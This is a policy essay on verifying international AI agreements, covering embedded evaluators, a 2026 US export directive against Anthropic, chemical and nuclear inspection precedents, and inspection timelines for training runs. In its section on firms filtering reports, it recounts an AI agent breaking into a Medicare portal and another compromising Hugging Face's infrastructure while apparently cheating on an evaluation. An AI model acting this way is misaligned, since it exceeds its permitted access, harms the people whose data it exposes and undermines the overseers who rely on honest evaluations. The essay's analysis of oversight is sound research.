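Inspectors invited in by a firm use no official powers, so the argument that they need the home state's consent doesn't apply. They can examine whatever the firm shows them, and the firm can ask them to leave.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they would have desks and access badges, and could publish their main findings, including what access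 the company had refused them, without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR sent six people, who work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

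METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared three weeks later and drew on a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An invited evaluator can evidently publish a conclusion that is awkward for the company, at least while the company is willing to allow it.

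Critics doubt that this willingness is worth much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

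A bank can't send its supervisor home, because the law requires it to accept supervision. Evaluators who enter an AI firm by invitation lack that protection. Amodei seems to accept that an invitation isn't enough, since his September essay asked governments to require other leading firms to grant the same access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, includes embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Access would be much more secure if Congress made it compulsory, but it would then depend on the home state's law.

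A firm's invitation also helps an inspectorate only to the extent that the firm is free to honour it. In June 2026 the US government took that freedom away from Anthropic for 18 days.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier, while Mythos 5, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws, was available to selected partners. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

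Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Irish Times reports that agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch.

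The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a particular company to get a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

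Mayer Brown considers the use of these powers new in several ways:

- The department had previously extended controls to model weights, but apparently never to a model as such.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software was not an export.
- A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.
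- It had never used the rule on military intelligence to require licences for every foreigner in every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The order took effect within hours, whether or not that argument is right.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the same weeks OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

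ENISA, an EU agency, waited much longer. Anthropic had offered it Mythos in early June, only days before the directive. Reports differ on whether any Europeans had used the model by then. The Irish Times wrote that the Commission had recently gained access, but on 1 July the Commission said that the offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

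ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was already testing the model that day. It still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

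The directive accounts for only 18 days of that wait. Another ten weeks passed after the government lifted it, while the Commission and the company were still talking. ENISA had no legal right to access the model, so both the home state and the firm could keep it waiting.

If an international inspector had been working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on 12 June, the order would have covered them even if they had been invited, unless they were American or otherwise exempt. The order would also have obstructed a supervisor with market leverage. If the Commission had demanded to test Mythos that week under the powers it gained in August, Anthropic would have had to risk either an EU fine for refusing or American penalties for agreeing. No firm has yet had to make that choice, but one with its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States would probably obey the US government.

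The order targeted foreign users of a product, and the United States had signed no agreement to admit inspectors, so the order is weak evidence of how the country would treat inspectors under a treaty it had joined. It does strongly suggest that general export law is enough to keep them out. A treaty would need to require each member to write an exemption for inspectors into its own export control law.

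According to CEPA, the episode led European politicians to fear an American "kill switch" and renewed calls for Europe to build its own models. At the G7 summit in France, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". The US government could grant or remove that access at will, so an inspectorate that relied on it would still need US consent.

### What the United States has already agreed to

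The United States has given foreign inspectors standing consent to inspect chemical plants, and the conditions it attached show what an AI treaty might face in Congress. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (Foreign Relations and Intercourse).

The government must first ask the plant's owner to let the inspectors in. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue one promptly if the government shows that the convention is in force and covers the plant, and that the OPCW chose the plant by the proper procedure. The government doesn't have to show any wrongdoing at the plant. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

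For most kinds of plant, the law also lets the government get this warrant for only one routine inspection of a site per year. For plants that handle Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, the government must also show that the visit won't take the national total above 20. An AI treaty would cover far fewer sites, but a limit of one visit a year would seriously constrain an inspectorate that wanted to check a training run more than once.

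Challenge inspections are harder to carry out. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause that someone has broken the law. The United States can't veto a challenge inspection under the convention, but an American judge who finds the accuser's evidence weak can refuse the warrant. Evidence of a secret training run might well be weak, since the inspection would be meant to find out whether the run exists.

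The government also decides who takes part in inspections. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team, and the president can object to an individual inspector without court review. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. Inspections don't extend to research data unless the convention requires it. An AI treaty that allowed a similar rule could deny inspectors much of what they would want to see.

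The widest exception lets the president deny any request to inspect a facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention lets states protect secrets through managed access, but it contains no general right to turn inspectors away. A president who used the exception would therefore breach the convention while acting legally under American law. If Congress attached the same exception to an AI treaty, the United States would have consented to inspections in advance but could still veto them in practice, because a president could easily connect almost any leading AI firm with national security.

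### Which state is the intermediary?

So far "the home state" has meant one government. But in the 60-day training run, a firm from state A uses a data centre in state B, and an inspectorate needs different things from each state. Arrangements like this are becoming common. Chatham House mentions US-backed data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. If the run took place in Norway, the United States would be state A and Norway state B.

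| Who has joined the treaty | What inspectors could get | What they might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Only state A | The firm's logs, its staff at headquarters and the model | Entry to the data centre |
| Only state B | Entry to the data centre, a count of the chips and the building's power records | The firm's executives, its internal records and perhaps the model |
| Both | All of these | Anything either state later withholds |
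| Neither | Satellite images, published information and whatever the firm volunteers | Nearly everything else |

State B can let inspectors into the data centre but may not be able to give them access to the model inside. The June letter covered re-exports and foreigners anywhere in the world, so a similar rule would still apply to an American model in Norway. An American firm would need a licence from the US government to let a Norwegian inspector test the model there.

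An agreement should therefore name more than one intermediary. It could make state A responsible for the firm's records, staff and models, and state B responsible for the building and the machines. That would also give the firm's home state a duty it doesn't have under the chemical weapons model.

State A's consent matters more than state B's, however. If state B stays out of the treaty, state A can forbid its firms to carry out large runs there, using the same reach that made the June directive effective. If state A stays out, state B can only refuse to host the run, and the firm can take it elsewhere. For the leading American and Chinese developers, the consent of the United States and China therefore matters most.

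### What a government's involvement protects

The home state also has legitimate reasons to want a part in inspections. One is that, unlike the inspectorate, it answers to voters. If inspectors leak a company's secrets or hold up its work for no good reason, citizens can vote out the government that let them in.

The June directive supports this argument only in part. The Commerce Department acted by letter, without giving the company written evidence. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a transparent and fair statutory process. Still, a customer could go to court, and the administration reversed its decision in under three weeks. An international body that made a similar mistake might take longer to correct it, especially if its members disagreed.

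Governments can also give firms legal remedies that an inspectorate might not. Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets to an OPCW inspector can sue the United States for compensation, and the government can't claim immunity. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. Before suing over a larger claim, the company must give a year's notice, during which the government has to seek redress through diplomacy. An inspector whose conduct made the United States liable would face at least ten years of U.S. sanctions.

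A company would be unwise to give up this protection for a promise from an organisation that it might not be able to sue. But the remedy comes after the harm and doesn't require the government to approve each visit. A state could let inspectors deal with its firms directly and still guarantee to compensate those firms for any damage.

Defence work is harder to accommodate. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models despite having labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An inspector with an employee's access might come across such work by accident, and no government would want a rival's national to see it.

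Euratom's exemption for defence material works because a state can keep its military uranium in separate buildings and accounts, but an AI company can sell the same model to a bank and to an intelligence agency. A treaty could exempt military customers and operations but still cover how the firm trained and tested the model. However, a government could call the training run itself military, and inspectors would struggle to dispute that without seeing what the government wanted to hide.

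## How governments can filter what an inspectorate learns

Even a government that has agreed to inspections can influence what the inspectors find out. State filtering is any omission, delay, rewording or refusal by a government that changes what the inspectorate learns about a firm. The definition leaves out motive because the inspectorate never hears of a dangerous training run whether an official hid the report or lost it. Motive does matter in choosing a response, which should be pressure if the government is hiding things, or more staff and training if it can't keep up.

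### Five forms of filtering

The table shows how five forms of filtering would apply to the 60-day training run, in which a firm from state A uses a data centre in state B.

| Form | What the government does | What the inspectorate sees |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | State A never requests the firm's safety test results | A declaration that is accurate as far as it goes |
| Not forwarding | The firm reports a failed test, and state A keeps the report | Nothing |
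| Delaying | State A sends the report on after the run has ended | A true report that comes too late to act on |
| Rewording | State A changes "the model escaped its test environment" to "a technical anomaly" | A milder version of events |
| Refusing entry | State B turns inspectors away from the data centre | The refusal |

A refusal, such as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, is the easiest form of filtering to notice. The hardest to notice is not asking, because the government hasn't withheld any document. A government that would rather not know can write a narrow questionnaire and truthfully forward every answer. If a treaty punished only refusals, governments would presumably switch to forms that are harder to notice.

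Inspectors can catch a national authority's rewording if they can see the original records, as IAEA inspectors can when they examine a plant's own books. An AI inspectorate that received only the authority's summary would have nothing to compare it with.

### Concealment, incapacity and honest error

An inspectorate seldom learns directly why a report was wrong or late, but the pattern of errors and delays can help it distinguish honest failure from concealment. Honest errors should sometimes make a state look worse than it is, which lies rarely do. If only the files that could embarrass the state arrive late, concealment is more likely, because a weak authority tends to be late with everything.

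Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, seems to be slow to report data breaches in general. An official audit found that 117 of its 165 breach notices over seven years (71%) reached the privacy regulator 50 or more days after the agency knew of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An agency that is late this often probably isn't singling out particular cases, though staff could still have deliberately delayed a few embarrassing ones.

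Inspectors can also learn from how a government responds to a challenge. A government that made a mistake can usually correct the record and let inspectors look for themselves, while one that is hiding something may produce a new explanation each time inspectors disprove the last. But a confused ministry can also change its story as officials find more files, so it helps to check each explanation against physical evidence.

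The best evidence is the government's own internal papers, which can show who knew what and when. But an inspectorate is unlikely to see them unless a parliament demands them or the government falls.

### Syria's chemical weapons declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW verified that all of the declared weapons and 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed, but it never accepted that the declaration was complete.

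The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) reports that over the next ten years Syria amended its declaration 17 times as a result of the OPCW's questions, adding a production facility, four research sites and several thousand munitions. Syria often told inspectors that the original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them. Syrian officials took part in every interview and watched inspectors collect every sample. From 2021 the government refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert, and the next round of consultations had still not taken place by September 2023.

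Al-Bab (2020) allowed that some of the early omissions could have come from oversight or poor record-keeping, but thought the Syrian government's unhelpful attitude had made concealment look more likely. The samples had already suggested concealment by 2016. Most contained unexpected or undeclared compounds, and the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016) judged many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible. Some of Syria's new information contradicted its earlier statements.

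Much stronger evidence came after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. In January 2026 the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme.

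In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. At the UN Security Council, Britain also spoke of active deception, while Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Deception seems much more likely than poor record-keeping, which might account for one forgotten bunker but hardly for weapons at several sites, implausible explanations and a visa refused to the expert best placed to question them.

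Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the OPCW said Damascus tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead the world about the scale of its programme. "Unsuccessfully" seems generous to the inspectors, who had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete but could not find these weapons until a new government helped them.

The new government has gaps too, but they look different. In January it told the OPCW that only 11 of the 23 people inspectors wanted to interview were available, according to that month's OPCW report in the same series. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The army opened an investigation, and Syria described the preliminary findings in its monthly reports to the OPCW. The cylinders are still missing, but a government that reports its own loss is probably struggling rather than hiding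 something.

Syria is an imperfect example of state filtering, because the weapons belonged to the state and inspectors had no firm to approach. Like Iraq before 1991, it shows how long a determined government can hide its own programme. It is weaker evidence that direct access to firms would help, except where a firm is willing to tell inspectors what its government wants to hide.

### South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments

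South Korea is a closer parallel to an AI firm and its home state. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77%. The government said it had discovered the experiments in June 2004, and that only the institute's president had authorised them.

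The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that the agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003 as a voluntary transparency measure, and that South Korea refused both times. Inspectors entered the centre in March 2004, the month after South Korea's additional protocol came into force, but South Korea would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

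If the government really knew nothing until June, that denial was an honest error, and its fault was failing to question its own institute closely enough. The refusals kept inspectors from finding out, so they still count as state filtering, whatever officials knew.

An older experiment is harder to classify as error or deception. In 1982, scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study how to separate plutonium from uranium. South Korea's stock list for 31 May of that year still listed the assembly as being in the reactor. In 1983 South Korea reported it as discarded and never irradiated, even though it had earlier reported the irradiation to the IAEA. The contradiction looks more like confusion than a careful lie, but the reports still concealed the experiment.

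IAEA inspectors found the first trace of the experiment in November 1997, when samples from the site contained two particles that matched no declared activity. The technique was new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

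The August declaration was also incomplete. The IAEA's own checks revealed some of the work to make uranium metal, and South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981, only after the IAEA asked about it based on published information. But once the investigation began, South Korea gave inspectors access to scientists, sites and samples, which Syria resisted for years.

The evidence on the South Korean government's motive is mixed. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the government itself deceived the IAEA and was treated more leniently than Iran. The IAEA's Director General called South Korea's failures to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The IAEA says its Board of Governors shared his concern.

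If inspectors had had direct access to the laser centre in December 2002, and been able to take samples there, they could have found the uranium up to 20 months before South Korea disclosed it. A letter to KAERI might have achieved much less. According to the government, the institute had hidden the work from the state, so it had little reason to tell a foreign inspector.

### Firms also filter

AI firms can withhold, delay and reword information, as governments can. A supporter of state-routed verification could argue that removing the government leaves the inspectorate dependent on the firm.

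OpenAI's breach of a Medicare data portal in June 2026 is a good test of this reply, because Australia's parliament obtained almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those papers, in Australian time:

- On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
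- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

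Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026). He also told Sam Altman that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026).

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the roughly 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. For up to 54 of those days, its security team may not have known what the agent had done, and so would have been unable to report it. The 29 days after it recorded the incident are harder to excuse. The email was also fairly mild. It said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, although it also listed what the model had read and offered a briefing.

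The Australian government then added a nine-day delay of its own, though it had no obvious motive to hide the breach from its prime minister. OpenAI had contacted the affected agency without going through Washington, and the message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. An inspectorate that took reports from firms would need someone to read them promptly.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a less clear example. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that an agent had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Stan reports that the agent was trying to cheat on its evaluation. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

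If Benifei is right, the duty to report directly to the Commission did not lead OpenAI to do so. However, the Commission couldn't yet enforce that duty, which may not cover incidents during testing. His complaint is also one politician's account, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI told the Commission anything privately.

### A simple model of reporting

Both designs can lose information, so the useful comparison is how much each loses. The following model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured its numbers.

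Let *h* be the chance that a firm reports a relevant fact, and *p* the chance that the state passes it on. The fact reaches the inspectorate with probability *h* under direct reporting, and *h* × *p* when it is routed through the state. If *h* were the same in both designs, direct reporting would deliver the fact more often whenever *p* is below 1. But a firm may tell a government more than it would tell an international body, because a government can search offices and prosecute liars.

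Suppose this compulsion raises *h* to 0.95 and the state passes on 70% of what it hears. Routing delivers 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

| Design | Firm reports | State passes on | Inspectorate learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the state | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Direct, from a reluctant firm | 0.60 | Not needed | 0.60 |
| Direct, from a more open firm | 0.80 | Not needed | 0.80 |

An inspectorate learns more through the state than it would directly from the reluctant firm, but less than it would directly from the more open one. To match direct reporting, the state would have to pass on at least 63% of what it heard for the reluctant firm (0.60 ÷ 0.95) and at least 84% for the more open one.

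Historical cases can't be used to estimate *p*, because successful filtering goes undetected. We know about the South Korean experiments because inspectors found particles and officials eventually confessed. The known cases could mean that most states forward nearly everything, or that some hide things well.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all facts alike, but governments have the most reason to hold back the serious ones. Suppose 80 of 100 facts are routine and 20 are serious. The state forwards 85% of the routine facts it receives and 10% of the serious ones, which is still 70% overall. The reluctant firm, reporting directly, discloses 67.5% of the routine facts and 30% of the serious ones, which is still 60% overall.

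| Design | Routine facts, out of 80 | Serious facts, out of 20 | All facts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the state | 64.6 | 1.9 | 66.5 |
| Direct, from a reluctant firm | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Routing through governments still gives the inspectorate more facts overall, but only about two serious ones instead of six. An inspectorate that judged governments by the number of reports they sent would choose the wrong design here. Routing could also deliver more of the serious facts than direct access, for instance if a government were alarmed by a firm and wanted foreign help.

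The model assumes that the state really tries to make the firm talk, but the two may collude. If officials and executives agree on what to say, the firm may never write the awkward report, and *h* falls along with *p*. Direct access doesn't fully solve this, because a government can also pressure a firm to keep quiet with inspectors. However, the two then have to keep their accounts consistent under questioning, which is harder if inspectors can speak to engineers as well as executives.

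The model also leaves out evidence that comes from neither the firm nor the state. Suppose that whistleblowers, satellites or chip records give the inspectorate a 30% chance of discovering any fact that reporting missed. This raises the figure for routing to 0.665 + 0.335 × 0.3, or about 0.77. Direct reporting rises to 0.72 with the reluctant firm and 0.86 with the more open one. The independent evidence adds 10 percentage points to routing, more than the original 6.5-point gap between routing and direct reporting by the reluctant firm. It could add more if firms and governments reported more honestly because they expected to be caught.

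Outsiders have exposed secret programmes before. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, and that IAEA inspections afterwards found violations. Satellites and chip records could help to expose undeclared AI computing power, but an inspectorate would depend largely on people inside the firm to learn of a failed safety test.

### When each design loses more information

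Verification routed through national governments is likely to lose more information when the firm matters to the government's economic or military plans, when a fact would embarrass officials, or when the national authority is too small to ask good questions. Direct reporting is likely to lose more when firms face no penalty for staying silent, or when the inspectorate has too few people to check what they send.

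These conditions can differ within a single training run. State B, which only hosts the data centre, may have little reason to hide how much power the building used, so an inspectorate might lose little information by going through its government. State A has much more at stake in the safety tests of its leading AI company, and those results would be the hardest for outsiders to obtain without the firm.

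In the model, routing beats direct access only because the state can compel firms to talk. A state could also do this by passing a law that requires firms to report directly to the inspectorate and punishes them if they don't. If firms took that duty as seriously as a duty to their own government, *h* would stay at 0.95 with no forwarding step, and routing would lose information whenever *p* was below 1. The government could still add facts of its own, such as intelligence that the firm was lying.

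## Whether state routing is too slow for training runs that last weeks

Even if a government forwards a firm's report in full, the inspectorate may be able to use little of it if it arrives after the training run has ended. Supporters of direct access can therefore argue that going through governments takes too long for AI. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the delay governments cause, since treaty drafters chose many of the existing deadlines and could have chosen shorter ones.

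### How long training runs last

The research institute Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, took up to about 90 days to train. If the trend held, a comparable run at the end of 2026 would take around 200 days, so the 60-day run in the example is probably short for a leading model. Epoch AI found slower growth, about 1.2-fold a year, across a wider set of notable models going back to 2010.

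Training runs can't usefully keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose progress increases what a day of computing can achieve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years that must finish by a fixed date has to start *L* years earlier, with worse technology, so what it achieves is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about 4-fold together. That makes *g* about 1.4 and the longest sensible run about 8.6 months. The uncertainty is wide (6 to 14 months), but on Epoch AI's trend the leading developers would reach the limit around 2027.

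Training also continues after the main run. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks and can add dangerous abilities. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for this stage. A developer can repeat it on the same base model, so an inspectorate might face one long run followed by several more of uncertain length. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on the main run but accept that international rules may eventually have to cover later training.

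### Why inspectors might need to arrive before the end

Whether a late check matters depends on what the treaty forbids. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely. Inspectors would have until that deployment to check compliance, and it may come months after training ends.

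Inspectors have much less time if the treaty bans certain runs altogether or requires precautions while a run is under way. The firm can save and use intermediate versions of the model during the run, and once the run ends, it can copy the finished model and start using it internally the same day. If the model never goes on sale, inspectors have no release date to work towards.

The IAEA faced a similar problem and based its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into weapon components. The 2022 IAEA Safeguards Glossary estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for material still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For AI, the comparable period would run from the violation until it can no longer be reversed, which for a banned training run is probably when the first usable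 version of the model exists.

### The existing deadlines

The chemical deadlines in the table come from the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The nuclear ones come from the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* and the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. Those for the Additional Protocol come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the AI Act's deadline for notifying models.

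| System | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Yearly declaration of past activity | 90 days after the year ends |
| Chemical | Declaration of planned work at Schedule 2 and 3 plants | 60 days before the year begins, or 5 days before the work if the firm plans it later |
| Chemical | Notice to a Schedule 1 facility | 24 hours, or 72 for the first inspection |
| Chemical | Notice to a Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours |
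| Chemical | Notice to a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant | 120 hours |
| Chemical | Challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice, then access within 108 hours of arrival in the country |
| Nuclear | Report of a change in stock | 30 days after the end of the month |
| Nuclear | Notice of a routine inspection | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants, a week for others, none for some visits |
| Nuclear | Access under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
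| Nuclear | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material |
| AI Act | Notification of a model above the computing threshold | Two weeks |
| AI Act | Report of a serious incident | Without undue delay |

The one-month goal covers plutonium and highly enriched uranium without substantial amounts of fission products, including plutonium separated from spent fuel. The three-month goal covers the same materials in spent fuel, and the one-year goal covers low-enriched and natural uranium. The IAEA can relax these goals for states it has concluded are free of undeclared activities. Even the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days in which a state could use the metal. The IAEA evidently accepted that it could not always arrive in time and would have to rely partly on deterrence.

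In both treaty systems, inspectors can get access much faster than they get reports. They can enter a sensitive nuclear plant on a day's notice, but the report they use to decide what to look for may be two months old. In a challenge inspection, inspectors should be inside the suspected site within five days of the notice, although no state has ever requested one.

### Time left in the 60-day run

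The time that inspectors have at the site before a run ends is:

time left = run length − (reporting + forwarding + assessment + notice + entry)

Applying this to the 60-day run takes some assumptions:

- The run starts on 1 March and ends on 29 April.
- Firms and governments use all the time the rules allow, and never more.
- The inspectorate takes seven days to assess a report and decide on a visit.
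- Inspectors enter one day after the notice period ends.
- Notice is 120 hours under the chemical rules, as for most chemical plants, and 24 hours under the nuclear and direct rules.

The treaty deadlines apply to the state's report, so they already include the time a government takes to forward what the firm told it. All figures are in days.

| Rules | Reporting and forwarding | Assessment | Notice | Entry | Time left |
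|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, yearly declaration | 395 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −348 |
| Chemical, planned work | −5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 52 |
| Nuclear, run starts on 1 March | 60 | 7 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Nuclear, run starts on 31 March | 30 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Direct, two weeks to report | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 37 |
| Direct, report 5 days before the start | −5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 56 |

The chemical rules produce both the worst result and one of the best, depending on how the state declares the run. The inspectorate learns of the run 11 months after it ended if the state declares it with the previous year's activities, but inspectors arrive on day 8 if the state declares it as planned work. Both declarations go through a government, so state routing can't explain the 400-day gap. Under the nuclear rules, the 30-day period starts at the end of the month, so the results depend on the run's start date, and a firm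 could gain a month of secrecy by starting early in the month.

The direct rules use the AI Act's two-week reporting period, which is assumed to start on the first day of the run. That fits the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, under which the period can start as soon as the firm knows that it will cross the threshold. If the period started only when the firm crossed the threshold, the deadline would depend on how many chips it used. With the 4,800 chips in the earlier example, the firm would cross on about day 60 and have until day 74 to report. With ten times as many, it would cross on day 6 and have until day 20.

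### How much of the delay comes from routing

The effect of routing can be isolated by starting with the direct rules, with two weeks to report, and adding only the steps that a government introduces. If the national authority takes seven days to check and forward the report and another three to approve the visit, the time left falls from 37 days to 27. The reduction equals the sum of those two steps, however long the other stages take.

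Routing through both state A and state B could take longer. If state A needs seven days and state B needs 12, the inspectorate waits 12 days if the states work at the same time and 19 if one waits for the other to finish. Drafters could avoid the longer wait by having the inspectorate contact both at once.

A ten-day delay would seldom ruin an inspection of a 60-day run. For a run of 8.6 months, or about 260 days, the same state-routed rules would leave inspectors 227 days, and even the slowest nuclear timetable would leave them 191. If leading developers' runs keep getting longer, the argument that state routing is too slow will get weaker, at least for the main run.

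The objection that state routing is too slow is much stronger for short runs. A violator that only wants to cross a fixed computing threshold can use more chips for less time, and 48,000 chips could do the work of the 60-day run in six days if they worked as efficiently. If a report came five days before the run started, direct inspectors would arrive with two days left. If they had to wait three more days for a government to approve the visit, they would arrive a day after the run ended. A short round of reinforcement learning would raise the same difficulty.

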